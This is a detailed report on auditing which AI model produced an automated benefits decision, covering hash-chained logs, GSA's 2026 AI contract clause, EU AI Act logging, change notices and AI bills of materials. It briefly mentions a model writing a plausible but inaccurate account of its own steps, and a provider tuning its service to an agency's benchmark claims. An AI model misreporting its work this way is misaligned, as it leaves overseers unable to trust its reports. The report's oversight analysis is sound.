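Some claims pass through more than one model. For example, one model might transcribe scanned medical letters and a second might write the assessment. If the first misreads a date, the second may wrongly find a gap in the evidence. The agency therefore needs a record of each model call, with a shared case number and the order of the calls.

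The hashes of the input and output are useless unless the agency also keeps the exact text. That text belongs in the case file, and the hashes connect the record to it.

### Chained hashes and outside timestamps

The claimant's lawyer might suspect that the agency tidied its records after the appeal arrived. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. Let $r_n$ be the $n$th record and $H$ a hash function. With each record, the software stores

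$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

so each value depends on the record and on the value before it. Changing one word in record 117 changes $h_{117}$ and every value after it. Anyone who holds a later value from before the edit can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

The agency could edit a record and recompute the rest of the chain in seconds, so somebody outside the agency has to hold one of the values. A timestamping service can do this. It receives only a hash, not the records, then adds the time and signs both. If the agency sends it the last value of each day, a single timestamp covers all of that day's claims.

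To check a chain, though, the auditor needs every record from that day, including those of other claimants. A hash tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one value is left for the timestamping service to sign. If an agency assesses 50,000 claims a year, or about 200 each working day, the auditor can check one record using that record and at most eight other hashes.

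A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time. The agency can also show that the record was not added to the log earlier if it starts each day's log with the previous day's signed timestamp, which nobody could have predicted. The entry for the refusal would then have been added between the evening of 2 March and the evening of 3 March.

The chain and timestamp cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. If a fallback model assessed the claim but the provider's system returned X's name, the agency's software would record X. The chain would preserve that false entry, and the timestamp would confirm only that the agency had recorded X on 3 March. The agency's own fields have the same weakness. If its software filled in an official's number for a refusal that nobody had read, the log would preserve that entry too.

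A chain also can't show that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. The auditor can look for missing records by comparing the number of records in the log with the number of decisions the agency issued and the number of requests on the provider's bill.

### The traceability paragraph in US contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US federal agencies. In March 2026 it released a draft contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have given agencies a large part of the model path. A system that used intermediate steps such as reasoning or retrieval had to summarise them in its output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, in the user interface. At a minimum the system had to include:

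- its intermediate actions and decision points, in summary;
- "Model routing decisions with accompanying rationale";
- its methods of retrieving data, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

The routing item would have supplied one of the fields that customers are least able to fill in themselves. But the paragraph did not cover model versions, filters or sampling settings, so a provider could have reported that it sent a claim to its larger model because the file was long, without identifying the checkpoint.

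GSA later revised the clause, and the version in force since 19 October 2026 is looser. It requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to the news site MeriTalk. If the system uses intermediate steps, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. The summary must appear in the user interface, if there is one, and be available through a documented API (the interface that other software uses). The API must also provide an audit trail. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

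It is unclear whether the clause still names routing. MeriTalk, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* do not mention it, but all three are summaries and may have left it out. A federal agency that needs records of routing decisions should ask for them in its own contract rather than rely on the clause.

Because the summary is limited to recorded steps, a provider that never records its routing decisions has nothing to summarise. The limit still improves on the March draft, which had the AI system summarise its own steps. A language model asked to explain what it did can write a plausible account that doesn't match what happened, so an entry that a router logged as it made its choice is better evidence. The API should also help, because an agency's software could copy each summary into the model-path record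 automatically.

The revisions also affected who owns the logs. The March draft counted most metadata and logs as government data, which the government would own. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported that commenters at a public session in July asked GSA to exclude them from that category. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA did so in the final clause. A federal agency therefore has a weaker claim to the provider's routing logs than it would have had under the draft.

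The final clause requires contractors to set up audit logging as part of handling government data, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Its 90-day preservation rule applies to incidents affecting government data. A doubtful benefits assessment is not normally such an incident, and even if it were, 90 days from 3 March would have run out on 1 June. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Legal 500 advises contractors to settle any conflict between this requirement and record-retention rules in advance. The agency would be safest copying every record to its own systems on the day it makes the decision.

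### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. If the agency were in the EU, its assessment system would fall into this category. Three articles of the Act deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs, as far as they are under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise.
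- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

None of them requires the log to contain a model version. Article 12 specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

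There is still a good argument that a log without model versions would fall short of Article 12, which requires logs to help identify situations that may lead to a risk or to a "substantial modification" of the system. Replacing the model could be such a modification, and it would be hard to detect from a log that doesn't identify the model. The Act does require the technical documentation to include a version of the system, but that describes the system as a whole and doesn't show what ran on a given day.

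The condition about control leaves a larger gap. In the Act, "provider" means whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the agency built its assessment system around a hosted model, the agency would be both provider and deployer, and the company hosting the model would only be a supplier. The agency would not control the host's routing logs, so Articles 19 and 26 would probably not require anyone to keep them.

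The six-month minimum can also be too short for appeals. Counted from 3 March, it ends on 3 September, the same month the auditor asks the question. If claimants can still challenge a benefits system's decisions after six months, an agency would find it hard to argue that six months suits the system's purpose. But a host or agency that considers only the six-month minimum could delete the log just before someone needs it.

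The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the agency's. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems in service before the start date, unless the design changes significantly. On either timetable, none of the three articles applied to the refusal of 3 March.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

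A log of benefits decisions is sensitive because it connects a person's medical file to a refusal and to the official who signed it. In bulk, even records without any text can reveal a lot. The final GSA clause introduces the term "Government Usage Context" for such records. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities.

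Most of the privacy problem goes away if the log contains hashes instead of text. The medical file can stay in the case system, where the agency needs it anyway for appeals. Short entries such as the recommendation need a secret random value in the hash, as short answers do in a signed receipt. When the agency has to erase a claimant's data, it deletes the text and the random values. The chain can still be verified because it depends only on the hashes. But the log still shows the pattern of use, so the agency has to restrict who can read it.

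Storage is a weak reason not to keep these records. At two kilobytes each, records for 50,000 claims a year take up 100 megabytes. A provider that logs a billion requests a day at one kilobyte each needs one terabyte a day, which is little for a company that runs data centres.

Providers have more reason to worry about trade secrets. Competitors could use a record of routing decisions and the reasons for them to learn how a provider saves money, and somebody could use a detailed reason for a filter's decision to evade the filter. But the agency could tell which claims to look at again from a short code for "capacity", "cost" or "safety", without seeing the router's formula. The provider could share only a hash of the details until there is a dispute, as it could with the model's identity. The March draft also barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation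 unless the law required it.

Recording the model path is hardest when the provider reveals nothing about routing. The seller of an AI product is often not the company that runs the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected to GSA's June draft in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), arguing that integrators and users cannot compel the disclosure of intermediate steps. Legal 500 notes that a contractor may depend on the model's provider for information about changes and incidents, although the contractor remains responsible under the clause.

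The objection is correct that small buyers lack the bargaining power to make a provider disclose its routing, and a log can't change that. The agency can still record that the provider disclosed nothing. After a few months it would know the share of its decisions for which the routing field is marked "unknown", which it could use when comparing suppliers or renewing a contract. A government that buys for many agencies has more bargaining power than any one integrator, which is a reason to put the disclosure demand in a shared contract clause.

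### Using a record that proves nothing about the weights

Suppose the provider announces in May that a routing fault sent some requests to the wrong model between 10:00 and 11:00 on 3 March. If the agency had saved exact times rather than just dates, it could review the 25 or so claims from that hour instead of all 200 or so from that day. If the fault affected 16% of requests, as the one at Anthropic did in its worst hour, about four of the 25 would have gone to the wrong model. The provider might be able to identify them if the agency supplied the request numbers. The host and region fields could shorten the list further, since a fault may affect only one platform or data centre.

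The record can also rule out explanations on the agency's side. If the system prompt and the guidance have the same hashes as in the approval tests, neither had changed. If the record shows that the official opened the assessment at 13:58 and signed at 14:05, the claimant's lawyer may reasonably ask whether seven minutes was enough to check a long medical file. The answer could matter more to the appeal than which checkpoint was used.

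Finally, the record preserves what the provider said before any dispute. On 3 March the provider reported that X had answered, with no fallback. If the provider tells the auditor in September that another model handled the claim, one of the two statements is wrong, and the agency can ask the provider to explain. Without a signature from the provider, the agency can't prove that the response contained the March statement. But the timestamp shows that the agency had recorded that statement by the evening of 3 March, before the claimant appealed, when it had little reason to invent it.

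## Contractual notice of model changes

The fields marked "unknown" in the agency's log will stay unknown unless the provider has a reason to disclose more, such as a contractual duty. A change-notice clause requires the provider to tell the customer about a model change before it happens or within a set time afterward. Some US federal contracts have included such a requirement since 19 October 2026, when GSA's AI clause took effect.

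### What a change notice has to settle

If the agency's contract says only that the provider will notify it of material changes to the model, the provider could quantize the weights in April, decide the effect was too small to be material, and say nothing. It could also replace the checkpoint in June and mention this in a changelog in July without breaching the contract.

The contract first has to define which changes require notice. "A change to the model" could mean a change to the weights alone, which would exclude changes to the system prompt, the filters and the router. Listing the covered parts of the served configuration avoids this ambiguity.

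The word "material" is harder to define. Limiting notice to material changes is sensible, because a host may update its serving software every week and nobody at the agency would read 50 notices a year. But a change can be material because of its type, such as a new checkpoint, or because of its effect on the answers. Quantization doesn't change the model's name, yet about 3% of decisions changed in Zhang and Chu's 8-bit experiment. A test based on effects is closer to what the agency cares about, but only the provider can measure the effect before the change. One solution is to agree on a set of test claims in advance and count a change as material if it alters clearly more recommendations than differ between two runs of the unchanged model.

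Advance notice works for planned changes, but notice of a change caused by a fault has to come afterwards. How soon the agency learns of the fault then depends on when the notice period starts. If the provider has seven days from the change, the agency knows within a week, but if the seven days start when the provider discovers the change, the agency may find out months later or never.

An auditor would most want the notice to give the exact time of the change, because the agency could then sort its decisions into those made before and after it. The notice should also identify the old and new versions and the parts of the configuration that changed, and include the results of the provider's own tests. If the change affected only some requests, the provider should list their request numbers so that the agency can match them with its log.

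A period in which both versions are available helps the agency more than a long warning. At 200 claims per working day, the agency receives about 4,200 claims in 30 calendar days. The old model can keep assessing them while the new one assesses the same claims in the background. Officials then need to read only the claims on which the two disagree, about 250 if the disagreement rate is 6%. Once the old model is gone, the agency can compare the new one only with stored answers.

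Finally, the contract needs to give the agency a remedy, such as a right to stay on the old version for a time, suspend the service or end the contract without a penalty. Otherwise, the agency can do little when it is notified of a change it doesn't want.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA issued its first draft on 6 March 2026, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). That was three days after the refusal in the example. Companies asked for more time to comment, and GSA moved the deadline from 20 March to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A second draft followed on 17 June. The official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.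 GSA issued the final clause on 28 September.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the final terms on successor models and testing, Legal 500 lists the deadlines, and FedScoop quotes the remedies. The table compares these with GSA's March draft.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access to old and new models together | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones; "reasonable effort" | The same periods; "reasonable efforts" |
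| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of a material change to the list of AI systems in use | 30 days' written notice of a "Material Change", such as adding or replacing a model |
| Changes that make the service worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying one | Notice within 7 days of identifying one |
| Retirement by an outside provider | No separate rule | Notice within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
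| The government's own benchmarks | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs if it broke the "unbiased AI principles" | At most 25% of the affected order |

The periods barely changed between March and September, but how firmly they bind the contractor and what the government can do afterwards did change. The access periods were only loosely binding from the start, and Zava warns against reading "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee. On a $2 million order, the cap limits what the contractor pays for decommissioning to $500,000.

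The March draft would have required the contractor to give 30 days' notice before adding a company that operates or licenses the AI system, or materially changing an existing one. The agency would then have known when a reseller moved the same named model to another host, where the precision and software might differ. This duty does not appear in Legal 500's table of final deadlines.

The March draft also let the parties to an individual order revise the whole paragraph on change notices by agreement. A buyer in a hurry could have given up the right to notice this way. The option did not cover the right to run benchmarks, which was in a different paragraph.

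The June draft gave contractors more protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exemption for trade secrets from the documentation duties, a cap on decommissioning costs, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The exemption need not weaken change notices. Weights are an obvious trade secret, but a notice that one checkpoint replaced another at 14:00 on 3 June reveals neither set. The exemption could matter more if a contractor claimed that its test results or filter rules were also trade secrets.

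*GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GSA also asked in June about covert changes to a model, particularly those that might result from foreign control. The final clause partly addresses this question. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. But contractors can disclose only what their due diligence finds, and it may miss a change that someone has tried to hide.

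### Which purchases the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. If the benefits agency were a US federal body buying its assessment model through GSA, the clause would clearly apply.

If the agency instead paid a company to review medical evidence, and the company's staff used a language model on their own systems, the contract would normally omit the clause. This is because the clause excludes a contractor's internal tools that the government neither receives nor uses. The model might influence just as many refusals, but the agency would have no right to be told when it changed. The contracting officer can still choose to include the clause, which would be wise for benefits decisions.

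Where the clause applies, it overrides the contractor's commercial terms (Mondaq, 2026), so a term allowing model changes without notice would have no effect against the agency. But the company running the model may have a separate contract with the contractor, and its promises there may be much weaker.

The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's ordinary regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It applies to solicitations issued since 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. Most contracts running on that date probably still lack it.

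### A retirement under the five-day rule

For example, Anthropic announced on Wednesday 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller covered by the clause would have had until 7 October to notify the agency. The agency would then have had 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison and 24 days to act on the results.

Anthropic provided that margin, which the clause does not guarantee. When an outside provider decides the retirement date, the contractor only has to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. For a preview model with two weeks' notice, five business days would be half the notice period. Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash on the day it announced the change, so a reseller could have met the five-day deadline after another model had begun handling the agency's claims.

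The agency can also lose its testing tools. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and the matching API to shut down on 30 November too. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them in the same weeks it needed to run them.

### Applying the clause to four changes

For a contractor that only resells the model, the duty to give notice and the ability to do so often come apart:

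| Change | Notice the clause could require | When the reseller could know |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | 30 days before, or 5 business days after the provider's retirement notice | When the provider announces it |
| Quantized copy of the same checkpoint | 7 days after somebody identifies a material decline | When the provider discloses it or tests reveal it |
| Filter update | 7 days after, if the filter becomes looser or performance suffers | When the provider publishes it or users see new refusals |
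| Accidental fault | Possibly 7 days, or 72 hours if it counts as an incident | When the provider reports it or answers go visibly wrong |

Notice is easiest to give when a new checkpoint has a new name. The reseller has to change the name in its own software, so it can plan the switch and give 30 days' notice. An alias is harder, because the provider can point it to a new checkpoint without the reseller doing anything. This still seems to count as replacing the model, but the reseller can't give 30 days' notice when it learns of the change on the day it happens.

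Most providers would probably not count quantization as replacing a model. That leaves only the seven-day rule, which covers changes that degrade the performance or truthfulness of the answers. Quantization could change many recommendations without lowering accuracy, so the provider could reasonably conclude that nothing had got worse.

The wording of the seven-day rule is also ambiguous. The March draft covered "any AI service change" that materially weakened certain properties. The final clause, as FedScoop quotes it, covers any "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other listed effects. If "material change" means only what it means in the 30-day rule, such as adding or replacing a model, then quantization and most filter updates fall outside both rules. The phrase may instead have its ordinary meaning, in which case it only adds a second threshold. Legal 500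 supports this second reading, since it describes the rules on declining safety and performance as separate, but GSA could clarify the wording in the formal rulemaking.

Loosening a filter triggers notice if it materially weakens the model's guardrails. If the provider instead tightened a filter, for example to block files that describe self-harm, the agency would have a right to notice only if somebody classed the resulting refusals as a decline in performance. The safeguards that Anthropic originally hid in Claude Fable 5 were of this stricter kind. A filter that passes blocked requests to a fallback model might trigger the 30-day rule instead, because switching on a fallback adds a model to the service.

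According to Legal 500, the clause also has a separate rule for emergency changes, presumably so that a provider can fix a dangerous flaw without waiting 30 days. The agency's main concern is how soon after such a change the provider must give notice.

The clause covers accidental faults least well, because the seven-day notice has to give the purpose of the change, which suggests that GSA had deliberate changes in mind. A fault might instead fall under the duty to report, within 72 hours, any incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The model's answers are government data, so a fault that corrupted assessments arguably affects their integrity. It is less clear that integrity is affected when a claim is sent to a different model that returns a fluent and complete assessment. In the August 2025 routing fault, most resellers would have had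 nothing to report until Anthropic told them what had happened.

### Industry's objections

Contractors' main complaint is that the clause makes them responsible for models they do not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised this in August, and Pullin and colleagues had already observed that a model's supplier may have no contract with the government and may not know that it is serving the government. Commenting on the March draft, GovWin had warned that small businesses that build on a commercial AI platform could struggle to issue notices for its frequent updates.

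The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), an association of federal contractors, said the June draft imposed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models. The council asked for a phased timetable. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) criticised the absolute wording of the "material change" duty and asked GSA to replace it. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

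GSA accepted part of this. Its June draft had assigned duties to companies by their role in the supply chain, such as developing or operating a model. NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews argued that the duties should follow the data instead, and the final clause ties them to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that only publishes weights for download never handles the agency's data, so most of these duties don't apply to it. The agency loses little by this, because the developer can't change a file that a host has already downloaded. The host can change the file, but the duties cover the host because it handles the data.

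The same rule covers the company that runs a closed model, since that company receives the agency's text. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that a subcontractor can be any supplier to the contractor, or to another subcontractor, that handles government data under the contract. A reseller therefore has to pass the relevant duties on to the model's host, but a small reseller may not be able to get a large AI company to accept them.

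GSA conceded less on the timetable. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new solicitations three weeks later. Contractors in GSA's large catalogue of standing contracts get somewhat longer because the change reaches them through scheduled updates. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), a GSA spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to clarify duties, cut duplicate compliance work and make the clause more commercially workable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the stronger right to suspend a model but hoped agencies and vendors had had enough preparation.

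A duty to give notice of model changes gives the reseller a reason to choose a host that promises notice. The objection about control is partly right, since a reseller can't report changes it doesn't know about, and punishing it for silence would not make the host more open. But without the duty, the agency would have to find out about changes alone, and it knows even less than the reseller and has no contract with the host.

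### Borrowing the terms for a private contract

GSA can put the clause in every new contract, but a private customer has to negotiate for it. Zava recommends copying the clause's structure at renewal and making its promises more specific. The customer should find out when the evaluation period starts and which address its software can call to reach the new model while the old one is still running. It should then run both models on the same cases and compare acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task.

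If the seller depends on another company's model, Zava would ask for that company's own notice as well as the seller's proposed migration dates. This is better than GSA's five-day rule in one respect, because the customer sees the original announcement rather than the seller's summary. Zava also argues for keeping a second model ready to take over, which GSA's clause does not provide for. A backup would be useful to the benefits agency, because a right to suspend a model at any time would help little if claims then piled up for a month.

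Notice terms depend mainly on the customer's bargaining position. A company that spends modestly on AI may get no promise about a hosted model beyond the provider's published policy. It could still ask for notice after a change, which is easy for the provider to give and doesn't restrict when the provider can make changes.

### When no notice arrives

A customer who receives no notice can't tell whether nothing changed, the contractor did not know about a change, or the contractor knew and kept quiet. Let $c$ be the chance that a change occurred in a given month, $k$ the chance that the contractor learned of it, and $h$ the chance that it then reported it. If contractors never report changes that did not happen, the chance of a change in a month without a notice is

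$$\frac{c\,(1-kh)}{1-c\,kh}$$

Suppose a change occurs in one month out of five, and an always honest reseller hears about half of the changes. Then $c = 0.2$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 1$, and the reseller's silence lowers the chance of a change only from 20% to 11%. If the agency also runs a benchmark check that catches half of all changes and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance further, to about 6%. The numbers are invented, but they show that honesty does not help much when the reseller is poorly informed.

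The seven-day rule gives contractors little reason to become better informed. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a decline, so a contractor that never tests its service may never have to report anything. A contract could instead start the period when the contractor should reasonably have noticed the decline, or require the contractor to run the agency's test claims every month.

The agency can also start the notice period itself. Under the final clause, it can run automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its own users, so the tests pass through the same filters and system prompt as real claims. If the results get worse and the agency sends them to the contractor, the contractor would have difficulty claiming that it has not identified a decline. It then has to explain the change or admit that it can't.

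This right also helps with two obstacles to testing described earlier. Some providers' terms restrict benchmarking, but the clause overrides any such restriction in the contractor's own terms. A hosted provider also sees the agency's test claims on the first run and could tune its service to them. The March draft classed benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors could not use to train or improve models, so such tuning would breach the contract, though a dishonest provider could still do it.

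The testing right, which covers "unsolicited ideological content", has critics too. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what this meant and feared that the government could use it to reject suppliers. The clause also lets the government choose other factors to test, such as whether the model assesses disability claims correctly, and that test does not raise the same problem.

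Benchmarks still can't show which part of the service changed. The agency needs the host's records for that, and the clause gives it less help in getting them. The March draft required documents on request, but only existing commercial ones, and the June draft exempted trade secrets. An agency with enough bargaining power should ask that an independent auditor be allowed to inspect the host's deployment log for particular dates, under a duty of confidentiality. For 3 March, the auditor would check which checkpoint the host had assigned to the model name and whether the router had diverted any requests that morning. The host would still keep the log itself, but it would have to falsify the log to hide a change, which is much more serious than failing to send a notice.

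## Government guidance on model identity and supply chains

An agency with little bargaining power would benefit from official rules on what every supplier must disclose about a model. The government documents that came closest to such rules in 2026 rely on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. Organisations use SBOMs mainly for security, searching them when a flaw is found in a common component to see which of their systems contain it.

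An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The benefits agency's auditor could use one to see which models the assessment system was supposed to contain. To identify the weights behind the assessment of 3 March, the auditor would also need an entry that specifies a single checkpoint and something linking that entry to the output.

### The G7's list for AI systems

The most detailed official list is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The US member was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The list has 50 elements in seven groups:

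| Group | Number of elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole system's name, version and producer, its components, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, lineage, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity, hash and licence |
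| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures such as filters, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements, and operating figures such as uptime |

These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and are voluntary. The working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may demand the same information under other rules.

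The list covers two of the four things "the same model" can mean: lineage and file identity. The author of the bill should describe each model's lineage, including any earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. The producer field can name several companies, such as one that did the original training and another that did the fine-tuning. A complete entry for Cursor's Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot, a connection that someone instead discovered by intercepting an identifier.

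Another element records that one component is "largely derived" from another. Software could use it to follow a chain of derived models from one bill to the next. However, the working group does not define "largely". A fine-tuned model clearly qualifies, but a small model trained partly on a larger one's answers might not.

### Which file to hash

Every model needs at least one identifier that software can look up. The working group recommends common schemes such as Package-URL but also accepts an organisation's own identifiers, so a provider could enter the name under which it sells the model. If that name is an alias, the entry doesn't identify a checkpoint. The version field might identify one, but if the producer gives no version, the author records it as unknown.

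A hash is more exact. The author enters the hash and the algorithm that produced it, such as SHA-256. But the working group's example of what to hash is "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". One supplier could hash only the weights and another could hash the weights, tokenizer and configuration together, so the same checkpoint would have different hashes in two valid bills of materials. Naming the algorithm doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't show which files were hashed. The IETF drafts also disagree about which files to hash.

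The wording seems to come from ordinary software, because the element's definition refers to an "executable component artifact", which describes a program better than a file of model weights. An author could avoid the ambiguity by hashing the kind of signed manifest that CoSAI recommends.

### A model reached over a network

Suppose the agency writes a bill of materials for its assessment system. The working group tells authors who do not have the file to mark its hash as unknown. External services go in the system group, where the author describes data flow and lists the interfaces the system calls. The table compares the agency's entries for a hosted closed model with those for an open-weight model run on the agency's own machines.

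| Element | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model run by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | The developer | The developer, and anyone who fine-tuned the model |
| Model version | The snapshot name, if there is one | The published version |
| Model hash | Unknown | Computed by the agency from its own copy |
| Lineage | Whatever the developer discloses | The publisher's statement, which the agency can test against the weights |
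| Data flow | Claim files go to the provider's interface and assessments come back | Claim files stay on the agency's machines |

For the hosted model, the bill adds almost nothing to the model name the agency already had. The provider has the files, so it could supply a much more useful bill with the hash filled in. The G7 document encourages providers to do this but doesn't require it.

Even a complete bill of materials from the provider would leave out much of the served configuration, because the list has no separate element for the system prompt, numerical precision or sampling settings. It would cover filters a little better. A safety classifier is itself a model, so a thorough author would give it its own entry and hash. A simpler filter, such as a list of blocked words, might appear only as an example of a security measure, and that entry could stay the same after the provider changed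 the words.

If the service uses a router to send requests to either X or Y, the data-flow description could explain that design, but it would not show which of the two received a particular claim.

The drafters also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own. They thought it important for security but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules. A bill of materials for a benefits system therefore need not show whether an official signs each refusal or the model issues it, even though a flaw in the model does more damage if nobody reads its assessments.

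The working group does not present the list as a complete defence, and says organisations have to connect their bills of materials to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. If the hash of the agency's hosted model is unknown, those tools could match the model only by its name and version.

### The general minimum elements

Two months later, on 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations from the US and 13 other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced a US list from 2021. Its additions include a hash for each component. The new list covers all software, including AI and cloud services, but it has no extra elements for models and refers readers to the G7 document for those. Like that document, it creates no new requirements.

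Some of its rules for writing a bill could help the agency more than the new hash field. An author who leaves out information must state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. If the agency writes the bill, it can list a hosted model's hash as unknown, but a provider writing the bill has the file and must either give the hash or admit to withholding it. CISA adds that customers may treat a bill as incomplete if the author withholds essential information, which could give a customer comparing suppliers a reason to prefer the one that discloses.

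CISA also expects a new bill of materials for every version or update, and separate entries for copies of the same component if their details differ. A host that ran X and a quantized copy of it would need to list both.

However, another rule lets an SBOM exclude files that are not code. Weights are numbers, so a supplier could argue that an ordinary SBOM need only list the serving software. The G7 list closes this gap by explicitly including models, which is a good reason to ask for both an ordinary SBOM and the information on the G7 list.

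Hosted services are hard to cover under this scheme because they change so often. CISA warns that sending a bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots through an interface instead. The burden seems manageable for models, because the agency's software could fetch the current bill every hour and alert staff only when a model's hash changed.

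The harder problem is accuracy, which an author's signature does not guarantee. CISA's minimum elements don't cover whether the contents are correct and complete, but CISA suggests that customers examine the software with analysis tools to find unlisted components. A company can do this with a program it has installed, but the agency using the hosted model can't, because the model and its serving software are on the host's machines.

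### Matching a bill to the agency's log

Neither list covers individual outputs, but a dated bill would be more useful alongside the agency's own records. The model-path record for 3 March shows that the provider's system returned the name example-model-2025-11-12 at 10:42. If the bill in force then linked this name to a hash, the auditor could compare it with the hash in the bill from the approval tests. A match would mean that the provider had stated both times that the name referred to the same file. A mismatch would show that the agency's test results belonged to another checkpoint, or that the provider had changed what it hashed.

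For this to work, the agency must save each signed bill on receipt. The provider would also have to add the times when each model began and stopped answering requests, which neither list requires. The SBOM timestamp records when the author last edited the bill, so a bill edited on 2 March might describe a model that went into service the day before or one due to replace it on 4 March.

The result would still rest on the provider's own statements. A bill of materials makes the claim about 3 March more precise and harder to change afterwards, but does not prove it.

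### Tracing Chinese base models

In the US, concern about China has driven some of the demand for better records of model identity. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. It focused on where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquired them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

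In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen argue for tracing by comparing AI models to telecoms equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American networks, even though an engineer can find a radio on a tower. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from, and the next company may do the same. They conclude that derived models are far harder to locate than equipment, and that replacing them can take months.

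The wide use of Chinese open-weight models supports the chairmen's concerns. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's figures omit companies that run the models on their own machines, so the chairmen warn that the figures could badly understate total use.

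The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two that bear directly on identity: a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Other recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The G7's lineage elements could serve the chairmen's purpose, but only if every company in the chain fills them in. Suppose a product's model is four steps removed from Qwen, and at each step the company has an 80% chance of naming the model it started from. The chance of a complete record is then $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The 80% is invented, and companies that adapt a model several times may well be worse at keeping records. Comparing weights, as Cisco's kit does, could fill some of the gaps in the record, but only where the weights are public.

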